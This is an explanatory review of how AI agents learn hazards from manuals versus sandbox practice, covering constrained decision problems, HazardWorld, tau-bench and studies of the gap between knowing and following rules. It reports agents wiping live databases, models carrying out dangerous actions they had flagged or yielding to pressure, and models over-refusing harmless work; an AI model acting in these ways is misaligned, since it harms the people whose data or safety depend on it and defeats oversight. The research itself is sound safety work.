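# Should AI agents learn hazards from documentation or from trial in sandboxes?

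## What counts as a hazard, and where can an agent learn about one?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools that let it read files, run commands, query a database or send email. These tools can also do damage, so an agent needs to find out which actions are dangerous. It can read about them in manuals, warnings and instructions, or it can act in a contained copy of the environment, where mistakes do little harm, and learn from what goes wrong.

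Learning by trial has the longer history. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, have studied "safe exploration" for well over a decade. Reading documentation became a serious alternative once agents were language models.

### Agents, environments and rollouts

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent works as a loop. In each turn the model plans and decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the result goes back into the model's input for the next turn. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, is also part of the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together.

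The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can change. The agent sees only part of the environment's state at any moment. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a test of tool-using agents, distinguishes the environment's state after an action, $s_t$, from the observation the model receives, $o_t$. This distinction matters for safety because the fact that makes an action dangerous may be in a part of the environment the agent hasn't looked at.

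A rollout is one complete run of an agent through a task, including its actions and their results. Anthropic distinguishes the record of a rollout from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Whether a rollout caused harm also depends on its outcome, so an agent's own account is weak evidence that the rollout was safe.

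### A database and a reset command

Suppose a company asks an agent to run a migration (a change to the structure of the tables) on its database of customer records. One of the agent's tools is a reset command that deletes every table, recreates them empty and applies all the migrations from the beginning. Running it on a test copy is routine, since the rows are made up and anyone can reload them, but running it on the live database destroys the company's records.

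The database toolmaker Prisma offered the command `prisma migrate reset` up to version 7 of its software, and warns on the command's page that all data will be lost. There are reports of agents causing such losses. According to Fortune (2025), an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives in July 2025, during a freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a rental-management platform that was down for 30 hours after an agent misread a routine task.

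The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. For agents, it is more useful to define a hazard slightly more narrowly, as a state or action in an environment that can cause harm the agent's task does not call for. Deleting the old database would not be a hazard if the company had asked the agent to retire it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point with a robot that must move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer asked only for the box to be moved, but should have added "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

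An action is rarely hazardous on its own. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which adapts a method from aviation and other high-risk engineering, defines an unsafe action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context", and the reset command fits that definition. The context can include other actions in the run. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then emails coworkers an explanation that names the treatment. Reading the calendar and sending an email were each fine, but the agent caused harm by putting private information from the calendar into the email.

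A sandbox is a contained copy or simulation of an environment in which actions are meant to have no outside effect. The term combines two older meanings. Security engineers use it for restrictions on what a program can reach, while AI researchers often use it for a simulator. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, ask for both restrictions and simulation, along with monitoring, a means of intervening and a preserved record, and they list "residual risk" as a component of every sandbox. For the migrating agent, a good sandbox would be a test database on a machine with no route to the live one. If that machine also holds the live password, the test database is a copy without containment. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables when a settings file pointed at the live system and the tool had no check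 for this.

### The constrained decision problem

Researchers on safe reinforcement learning have a standard way of writing down what such an agent should do, the constrained Markov decision process. In the simple form that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, with the notation shortened, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le \kappa$$

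Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions. $R$ is the total reward for the task over one rollout, $C$ is the total cost from unsafe events in that rollout, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many rollouts under the policy. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most the limit $\kappa$. If $C$ is 1 when the agent destroys live data and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of destroying live data, and $\kappa = 0.001$ allows that, on average, once in a thousand rollouts.

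If a developer handles hazards by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, a penalty that seems severe can still be too small to deter the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a migration has failed halfway and the agent can recover in two ways. Careful repair works in 90% of runs and never loses data. A reset always gives the tables the right structure, which counts as finishing the migration, but in 1% of runs the connection leads to the live database and the reset destroys it. If a finished migration earns 1 point and each destroyed database subtracts $c$ points, the reset is worth $1 - 0.01c$ on average and the repair 0.9, so the reset scores higher whenever $c$ is below 10. A developer who chose $c = 5$, thinking a penalty of five times the value of the task severe enough, would get an agent that wipes a live database in one run out of a hundred.

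In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue for constraints mainly because nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not make the agent safe during training, which matters if it trains outside a sandbox. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car. If the fine per collision is fixed, high enough pay per trip makes reckless driving worthwhile. Under a constraint, the developer picks an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

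*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) also gives a mathematical argument against fixed penalties. It considers the problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$, but no fixed penalty on $\sin x$ produces it. A coefficient below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and one above 1 gives $x = 0$, which meets the limit but leaves $\cos x$ higher than necessary. The paper's other objection, which may be more persuasive to readers outside the field, is about accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning.

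The constraint has a weakness too, because a limit on average cost still permits some disasters. With the invented figures and $\kappa = 0.001$, the agent cannot reset every time, but it can still reset in one run out of ten and repair in the rest, for an average cost of exactly 0.001 and a slightly better average reward of 0.91. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this weakness as a reason why the standard formulation does not suit hard requirements. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which limit the cost in each separate state or the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. For irreversible harms, one of those is probably closer to what the company wants.

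An agent can also satisfy any limit by doing nothing, which is why the reward stays in the problem. Yang and colleagues adapt the formulation to language-model agents by maximising the success rate on authorised tasks while keeping the rate of forbidden effects below a limit. They separately measure over-refusal, in which the agent declines or stops when the action would have been safe and wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 also blocked 99.5% but completed 58.7%, so an agent can block that many unauthorised actions and still complete more of the authorised tasks than GPT-5.5 did.

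This leaves open where the cost function comes from. Critics of the approach object that a designer who can get a reward wrong can also get a cost wrong, so constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere. Ray and colleagues concede that someone must specify the costs, but reply that people's judgements can help train a cost function just as they can a reward function. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. That seems right for the database, where the rule "do not destroy live data" holds whether the agent is migrating tables or fixing an invoice.

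### Mechanics and rules

Documentation here means any written account of an environment that an agent receives. It contains two kinds of information about hazards. Some of it describes mechanics, such as the fact that a command drops every table, and some of it gives rules about what the agent may do, such as never running that command on the live database. For example, Prisma's guide *Development and production* lists the steps that the reset command carries out and, within a few lines, warns that the command "should never be used in a production environment".

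Mechanics and rules belong to different parts of the decision problem: mechanics describe how actions change the state, and rules concern the cost. Yang and colleagues build their test tasks on that division. One component contains the tools and their effects, and another, which the agent never sees, contains the forbidden states. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) treats a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" as something to translate directly into a cost function.

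An agent that knows only the mechanics knows that a reset deletes everything, but it can't tell whether the loss matters to anyone, and on the test copy it doesn't. An agent that knows only the rule will avoid the reset command on the live database but may still delete the data another way. Madden, who writes for Prisma and has its new version to promote, lists several. One command makes the database match the current code and deletes whatever no longer fits. Another uses a scratch database for planning and empties it at the start of every run, so putting the live database's address in the wrong settings field is enough to erase the live database. A rule against resets covers neither case, though an agent that understood the mechanics could work out the danger. True statements about mechanics can also mislead. For example, Madden quotes an error message which explains that adding `--force`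 lets a command run without asking the user.

The agent also can't learn from either kind of text which database it is connected to. That is a fact about the current state, so the agent has to check.

Trial in a sandbox supplies the two kinds of knowledge very unequally. An agent that runs the reset on a test copy sees the tables disappear, which is the mechanics at first hand. It sees no harm, because on a test copy there is none. It can learn the rule only if whoever built the sandbox has added a danger signal, that is, feedback separate from the task reward that marks an action or a run as unsafe. So someone still has to decide that wiping this database counts as a disaster, and the signal is their rule in numerical form. (Whether a lesson from the copy holds on the live system is a further problem, the sim-to-real gap.)

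### Where the lesson is kept

Wherever a lesson comes from, a language-model agent can keep it in its prompt, an external memory or its weights. The prompt is the text that the model processes when it produces an answer, and it can include standing instructions from the company. An external memory is a store outside the model, such as a set of files or a database of notes, from which the agent fetches what seems relevant. For example, *SafeMind* (2025) presents an agent that retrieves safety constraints from a knowledge base, first for the task and then again for its draft plan. The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and developers change them by further training, or fine-tuning.

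Each place an agent can store a lesson has drawbacks. A prompt has limited room, and its contents are gone in the next run unless something reloads them. A note in external memory helps only if the agent retrieves it before acting. A lesson in the weights is present in every run, but people cannot read it, and correcting it takes more training.

It is tempting to pair documentation with the prompt and trial with the weights, since that is how many systems work. The pairing is a habit. All six combinations are possible for the reset command:

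| Where the lesson is kept | Lesson from documentation | Lesson from trial |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The company copies the manual's warning into the agent's instructions | An engineer sees a practice run empty the test copy and adds a warning to the instructions |
| External memory | The agent looks up the manual's page on the command before using it | The agent saves a note about the practice run and finds it again at the next migration |
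| Weights | The developer fine-tunes the model on the manual | The developer trains the model on many practice runs, with a cost for each wiped database |

Existing tools already span more than one column. Harbor, a software framework for running agents in test environments, provides the same environments for training a model and for improving its prompt. Chua and colleagues start from examples of good and bad behaviour, including game runs that end in the player's death. They infer constraints in ordinary language from these examples, then use the constraints to fine-tune a small language model. Their experiment was only a proof of concept in a text-based navigation game, but it shows that a lesson from experience can be written down and then trained into a model's weights.

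This makes the two sources harder to compare. If an experiment gives one agent a manual in its prompt and trains another agent's weights on sandbox runs, the agents differ in both the source of their knowledge and where it is stored. Either could explain a difference in safety.

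## How does an agent turn written warnings into safer behaviour?

A warning such as "never reset the live database" affects an agent's behaviour only if some mechanism connects it to the states the agent can reach and the actions it can choose. In the constrained decision problem, that mechanism must extract the cost $C$ and the limit $\kappa$ from the text. Researchers first built a specialised network to do this and later used pre-trained language models instead. Developers of today's agents mostly put the warning in the prompt and rely on the model to apply it, though some have tried to train it into the weights.

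### A map of forbidden squares

In 2020, researchers on safe reinforcement learning still mostly wrote their constraints as mathematics. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) wanted to let people without mathematical training constrain an agent in ordinary English. For *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, they built a benchmark called HazardWorld and an agent to go with it.

In the simpler version of HazardWorld, the agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid and sees only the 7 by 7 area around it. It earns points for collecting a ball, a box and a key. Lava, water and grass are scattered across the grid, and one sentence tells the agent what to avoid. Some sentences set a budget, such as walking on lava at most five times. Others set a minimum distance from a hazard, and others make a square dangerous only after some event, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking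 on grass." Crowdworkers wrote the sentences after being told what was dangerous and asked to warn a friend. They produced 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for a version with a simulated robot.

The first part of the agent, the constraint interpreter, takes in the sentence and the visible squares and produces two outputs. One is a mask $\hat{M}_C$, a grid the size of the agent's view with a 1 on every square the rule seems to forbid and a 0 elsewhere. The other is a number $\hat{h}_C$, the violations the rule allows. Given the warning about lava, a correct interpreter marks every lava square in view and outputs 5. The agent then computes a second mask, which holds this value on each forbidden square:

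$$\sum_{t=0}^{t'} \hat{C}(s_t, a_t; x) - \hat{h}_C$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $t'$ is the current step, and the sum counts the violations so far. After three steps on lava the value is $3 - 5 = -2$, and after six it is $+1$, so the agent is over its budget. The agent's second part, the policy network, takes both masks and the view as input and chooses a move.

The interpreter learns what "lava" refers to from trial in a simulator as well as from text. In the first stage of training, the agent wanders at random for about 5,000 runs, and the environment supplies the true mask and budget for each sentence so that the interpreter can learn to predict them. The policy network starts learning to collect objects only after this stage, with the interpreter supplying the costs.

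For the final test, the researchers used new maps and new sentences, changed the rewards so that picking up the key lost points, and switched off the danger signal. In the best cases, their agent earned 11 times the reward of existing approaches and broke the rules 1.8 times less. The main comparison was with a network that combined the text and the view and chose an action directly from them. Keeping the interpreter separate let the agent reuse its knowledge of hazards when the task changed. The agent could also follow several rules at once, by adding their masks, after training on one rule at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute scores leave a lot of room for improvement.

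For the migrating agent, the mask would mark the connections on which a reset is forbidden. These can be harder to recognise than lava squares, because a live database and its test copy can look identical until the agent checks the address.

### Costs inferred from free text

HazardWorld's interpreter needed labelled examples of forbidden squares. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, did without them by using two language models that already understood English. First, GPT-3.5 shortens the rule to its core. A smaller model then turns the shortened rule into a vector $h_c$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Meanwhile a set of templates describes the agent's current situation in words, and the smaller model turns that description into a vector $h_o$. The predicted cost is

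$$\hat{c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the cosine measures how close the two meanings are and $T$ is a threshold, 0.4 on the HazardWorld grid. If a description of what the agent is doing comes close enough to a description of what it must not do, the system counts a violation.

After fine-tuning on pairs of rules, the system caught 98.0% of violations, up from 86.6%, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. On some tasks, agents trained with it broke the rules less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the false alarms, which trained the agents to avoid risky but allowed actions.

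This method doesn't require anyone to write a cost function, but someone still has to write the templates for the descriptions, and a fact missing from a description can't affect the cost. If the template for a reset leaves out which database the agent is connected to, resetting a test database gets the same score as resetting the live one. Even if the template includes that fact, a similarity measure may well place "the agent resets the test database" close to "never reset the live database" because they share most of their words, although the difference between "test" and "live" determines whether the reset does any harm.

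This method also judges each moment separately, while many rules concern a whole run. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has 10 health points, loses 3 whenever it touches lava and must not die. The fourth touch kills it, even though that touch, viewed by itself, is the same as the first. If the penalty arrives only at the fourth touch, the agent learns little about the three earlier touches that made it fatal.

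Their method handles these problems in two steps:

1. To find the step that broke the rule, they train one encoder for runs and another for rules, using recorded runs that each end at the moment of a violation. Training pulls the vector for the complete run towards the vector for the rule it broke, and pushes the vectors for the earlier steps away. The similarity should then jump when the violation happens.
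2. To spread the blame, a further component predicts one cost for the whole run and learns costs for the earlier steps that add up to it:

$$\hat{c}_1 + \hat{c}_2 + \dots + \hat{c}_{T-1} \approx \hat{C}$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the predicted cost of the whole run, $\hat{c}_t$ is step $t$'s share of that cost, and $T$ is now the step at which the agent broke the rule. During training, a step with a detected violation is assigned a cost of 1, and any other step is assigned its predicted share.

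Dong and colleagues tested this with over 200 rules on the HazardWorld grid and a robot task. Their agents broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained with hand-written violation checks, for similar rewards. The predicted penalties worked better than the correct ones because the correct ones arrived only when the run was already lost. Removing the second step mostly eliminated the advantage. The trained system also worked on a different grid with other hazards, without retraining.

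Spreading the penalty over earlier steps would matter for the database too. Suppose the agent edits a settings file so that it points to the live system, and twenty steps later runs the reset. The edit was the mistake, but only the reset breaks the written rule. A small penalty on the edit could teach the agent to avoid it, but could also teach it to avoid legitimate edits to the same file, which are far more common.

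### The policy document in the prompt

A modern language model can read rules without special training, so a developer can put the whole document in the prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this arrangement, set in customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent's prompt contains a policy document that explains the database, the procedures and the restrictions. The agent can't see the database directly. For the airline, it has 13 tools, six of which change records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see.

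The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The number of free bags depends on membership level and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A company with a dangerous reset command can likewise block it on the live connection or warn against it in the prompt. The block works whatever the model does, while the warning works only if the model applies it.

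A run automatically scores 1 if the final database exactly matches the one correct result and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues concede that a passing run may still have broken the policy, for instance by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm. This is a serious gap for studying hazards, because an agent that ran a reset without checking its connection would pass if it happened to be on the test copy.

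They also introduced a measure of reliability, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at a task:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs. An agent that succeeds in 6 runs out of 8 has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only $15/70$, or about 0.21. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt and under 25% in all of eight. Most failures in τ-bench are ordinary mistakes and not disasters, but for an action that can destroy records, the score over repeated attempts is the more relevant one.

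To find out how much the document contributed, the researchers deleted it from the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks but from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, while the airline's are arbitrary. GPT-3.5's score barely changed on the airline tasks, probably because it couldn't apply such complicated rules even when it had them. A document therefore seems to help most when an outsider couldn't guess its rules and the model is good enough to use them. For example, a current model needs a manual to learn which of the company's servers holds customer records, but hardly needs one to learn that wiping those records is bad.

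*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a simulated phone. Here the scorer checks conditions in the final state, for example whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues also compared the policy with a version that gave a more detailed workflow for each kind of problem. The detailed version slightly improved results in normal use but lowered them when the agent had also received the correct sequence of actions. They suspect that the extra text confused the agent.

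Scoring by exact match is only as reliable as the answer key. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that the latest release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks, which number about 165. Small differences between older scores therefore probably mean little.

More recent work with GPT-5.4 suggests that a policy in the prompt is still not enough. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, found that most requirements in the three policies concern procedure, such as first identifying the customer or getting a confirmation. These make up 67.4% of the airline policy's requirements and nearly all of the other two's. In the telecom policy, 54% of requirements also specify an order. A check on the final risky call comes too late for many of these. Their system converts the policy into a graph of steps. Before each of the agent's replies, a second model finds the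 first missing step and prompts the agent to do it. The average pass^4 rose from 0.42 to 0.62, and the telecom score rose from 0.19 to 0.61.

The second model mattered as much as the graph. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the full system reached a pass^4 of 0.68, compared with 0.25 for the plain agent. Putting the same graph in the agent's own prompt, without the second model to track progress, gave 0.33. On 40 shop tasks, this prompt-only version lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.35.

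In the graph for a reset, the agent might read the connection address, take a backup, ask the user and only then run the command. Each step is easy to state in a manual, but the agent has to track which ones it has done.

### The document in the weights

Long documents add computation to every run, because the model has to process them again each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, report that the policy document makes up about 35% of the input in the τ-bench benchmark and that some commercial policies reach about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to train the policy into the model so that the prompt would need only the policy's reference number.

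One study tested what makes a policy hard to follow, using a program that generates artificial policies of controlled difficulty. The number of databases made little difference. Adding tasks lowered success gradually, and nested conditions (an "if" inside another "if") lowered it sharply. With five tasks and the policy in the prompt, the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 82% success at one level of conditions to 53% at three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 75% to 6%.

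The airline's baggage rule is a real example of such nesting, with nine combinations of three membership levels and three cabins. Liu and colleagues reproduce a long conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 found the reservation, compared flights and rebooked them correctly, then charged a silver member in economy for a second bag that should have been free. A rule for resets can easily become just as complicated. It might allow resets on test copies, except those with real customer data, unless the data owner has approved the reset and a recent backup exists.

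The training method has several stages. A language model sorts the policy's statements into facts, required behaviours, simple conditions and complex conditions. It then writes training material suited to each kind:

- paraphrases and questions with answers for facts
- model responses for behaviours
- thousands of worked cases for conditions

The researchers train the agent's model to predict all of this text, and then fine-tune it on between 1,000 and 30,000 complete example runs. These are the success rates at three levels of conditions, with 30,000 example runs:

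| Model | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning on example runs only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 36% | 47% |

The weaker model improved greatly with training, but the stronger one did better by reading the policy. Liu and colleagues think the extra training damaged abilities that the stronger model already had. In a further experiment, Qwen3 scored 58% after training on example runs that included its own reasoning, slightly above its score with the policy in the prompt. On a version of τ-bench's shop tasks where the customer states everything at once, the full method raised success from 27.0% to 28.7% and cut the input by about a third.

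The automatic sorting was also less thorough than these averages suggest. On τ-bench's policies, it identified every complex condition but only 60% of the facts and 55% of the required behaviours. A sentence that names the live server states a fact, so the sorting could easily miss it.

### Foresight, gaps and open terms

The great advantage of a written warning is that it can work before anyone suffers the harm. In HazardWorld's final test, the agent received no penalties and had to act on sentences it had never seen. One line in a prompt can stop an agent from resetting a live database even once, whereas an agent that learns only by trial has to wipe some data first, even if only in a sandbox.

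People can also inspect a document before the agent acts on it. Kang and colleagues checked their generated graphs by hand against the original policies, looking for missing requests and steps in the wrong order. Inspection becomes harder once a model has been trained on the document. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained Qwen3 model about the details of its policy, its score fell from 59 to 13 out of 100 as the number of example runs grew from 1,000 to 30,000. The untrained model scored 76 with the policy in its prompt. Over the same range, the trained model's success on tasks rose from 16% to 47%, so an auditor who questioned it about the policy would learn little about how it would act.

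A document covers only what its writers thought of. Lou and colleagues point out that whoever writes a cost function must know every harmful object in the environment, and the same is true of a manual. Suppose the company's manual covers the reset and every related command but omits the backups. The migration runs short of disk space, the agent deletes some old backup files to make room, and nobody can undo the next mistake. A cost function built from the manual would not penalise that deletion. Forbidding the listed shortcuts may even push the agent towards an unlisted one, since it still gains by finishing the task.

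A language model's general knowledge gives it some protection here that HazardWorld's agent lacked. The τ-bench experiment without the policy suggests that this knowledge replaces common-sense rules fairly well but local rules badly. For example, an agent might well leave a folder called `backups` alone but delete one called `tmp_old`, even if the company keeps its backups there. HazardWorld offers no evidence on incomplete warnings, because Yang, Hu and colleagues had a student remove any sentence that did not clearly describe the states to avoid.

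Documents also go out of date. Suppose the manual names server A as the live one, but the company then moves its live data to server B and uses A for testing. An agent that follows the manual will refuse harmless resets on A and be willing to run a destructive one on B. If the manual is in the prompt, someone can fix this by correcting one line, but they have to remember to do it.

If a model has learned the manual through training, a correction in the prompt may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues gave their trained model new rules, it succeeded in 25% of tasks if the prompt listed changes to parts of the old policy, and in only 5% if the prompt contained a complete replacement. The same model without the training succeeded in 53% when given the current policy. The training method also makes a difference. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) ran a similar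 test, in which a policy kept its name while its conditions changed, and found that its three-stage method handled the change better than the alternatives it tried.

A document can be complete and current and still be ambiguous. "Never reset the production database" does not make clear whether the rule covers a staging copy (a rehearsal version of the live system) that holds real customer records, or a test database that the sales team needs for a demonstration tomorrow. Lou and colleagues found that a rule's wording greatly affects how often an agent breaks it. On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, their agent broke the rule 6.8 times per run when given the original sentence, and 3.2 times when GPT-3.5 had condensed it first.

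But those sentences, though wordy or indirect, each had one right meaning. HazardWorld's crowdworkers also knew the hazard before they wrote about it, and Yao and colleagues rewrote τ-bench's customer instructions until each task had a single possible outcome. These experiments measure how well a system recovers a meaning that someone had already settled, but not whether it detects that a rule's meaning is unsettled. A model asked to condense the rule about production databases will probably reduce it to one reading, and the shortened rule will look as definite as any other.

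The agent can ask the user to confirm an action before taking it. The airline policy in τ-bench requires the agent to list the details of any change and wait for an explicit yes. Confirmation helps only if the user understands the consequences of agreeing. In one of the benchmark's retail runs, a customer wanted to exchange two items and approved the first exchange, unaware that the policy allowed only one exchange per order. The agent went ahead, and the customer could no longer exchange the second item.

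## Does an agent that knows a rule follow it when it acts?

Even complete, current and clear documentation prevents harm only if the agent applies it at the right moment. The knowledge-action gap is the difference between recognising a risk when asked and avoiding it when acting. If the gap is large, better manuals will do little for safety, and improvements will have to come from practice or from controls outside the model.

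### Three tests from the same runs

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap by testing each model three times on the same dangerous situations. They used ToolEmu, a sandbox in which a language model plays the part of the tools and invents their results. Its 144 tasks cover 311 tools. Agents produced 934 runs on these tasks, and a language model picked out the 524 that contained a risky action. After removing duplicates and checking the rest by hand, the researchers kept 328 runs and turned each into three tests:

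- The knowledge test gives the model a short summary of the situation and the action, and asks whether the action is risky. In one summary, a user's disk is nearly full and the agent "deleted the files without verifying their importance".
- The identification test asks the same question about the full record of the run, with every tool call and result.
- The execution test cuts the record off before the risky action and lets the model continue as the agent. Another language model scores the result from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning completely safe, is a pass.

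All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. On average they passed the identification test 78% of the time and the execution test 13% of the time. These are the pass rates for seven of them:

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
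| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

More capable models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better than the others.

The design probably exaggerates the gap. All 328 runs are risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on the first two tests. The summaries also make the knowledge test easy because they point out the mistake with the words "without verifying", while in the full record the model has to notice that a step is missing. The execution scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the researchers picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

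### Newer models

The models in these tests date from mid-2023 to early 2025. Later studies used different situations, so their results can't be compared directly with those in the table, but they show whether the gap persists.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) also cut recorded runs at the dangerous moment and had 20 models write the next thought and action. They included cases in which carrying on is safe. Sometimes no action can both do what the user asked and avoid the risk, such as when the user asks the agent to reset a live database with no backup. The agent then has to refuse, ask or propose something else. In other cases at least one action is both safe and useful, such as when the request is to reset a test copy.

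The leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, acted unsafely in 27 to 40% of the cases with no safe way to comply and in 5 to 7% of those with one. Ordinary open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) acted unsafely in 58 to 83% and 12 to 22% of these cases, respectively.

In the most common unsafe pattern, the agent's thought didn't mention the risk and its action carried out the request. Models that stated the risk usually acted more safely, but Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely about half the time after describing the likely consequences. These results suggest that much of the problem today is that agents don't notice the hazard. A manual can't fix that if the agent doesn't connect it to the case at hand. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because human annotators agreed on how to label the thoughts only 64% of the time.

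*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on the same eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task came in several forms, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The request was always innocent, and the danger was in the scene. For example, someone asks for a buffer solution, but the two bottles on the bench contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. If the model declined, a scripted operator urged it to go ahead, up to three times.

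The share of unsafe runs rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and the increase came entirely from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's share rose from 2% to 80%. In one run it noted that mixing the two bottles would release chlorine gas, then poured anyway and planned to mention the gas in its final report. Across all models and settings, the model had flagged the hazard beforehand in 73% of unsafe runs.

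The three closed models showed no such increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol acted unsafely in at most 10% of runs in any setting, but when controlling the robot they left 28% and 20% of harmless tasks unfinished, partly because they refused too often. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original dangerous request in 2 of 220 robot-control runs, but gave in to the operator in 54 more. Across all the models, most reversals followed a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard.

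The 2025 finding no longer applies to every model. The gap between knowing a rule and following it remains wide in open-weight models, which many companies use. The best closed models have narrowed it, but some of them refuse safe work as a result.

### Judgement without control

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, looked for the cause inside three open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. The model's knowledge of the rule might fade by the time it chooses an action, or it might survive but have little influence on the choice. To find out which, they presented each scenario once as a question with the answers ALLOW and BLOCK, and once as a choice between tool calls. They then measured the model's leaning in each case:

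$$m_J = \log p(\text{ALLOW}) - \log p(\text{BLOCK})$$

$$m_A = \ell(a^*) - \log \sum_{a \neq a^*} e^{\ell(a)}$$

Here $a^*$ is the forbidden action, the sum runs over the alternatives, and $\ell(a)$ is the model's length-adjusted log probability for action $a$. Lower values are safer in both cases.

The knowledge was still present when the model chose an action. A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state while it was judging actions, could still separate forbidden from permitted actions using the model's state while it was choosing. At its best, the classifier correctly ranked a forbidden action against a permitted one 76 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

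Next, the researchers altered the internal state in the direction that pushes the judgement towards BLOCK. This reliably moved $m_J$, but it moved $m_A$ less than 4% as much as an equally large change in a direction derived from the action choice. These models seem to judge and to choose by largely separate means, so training a model to judge better may not make it act better.

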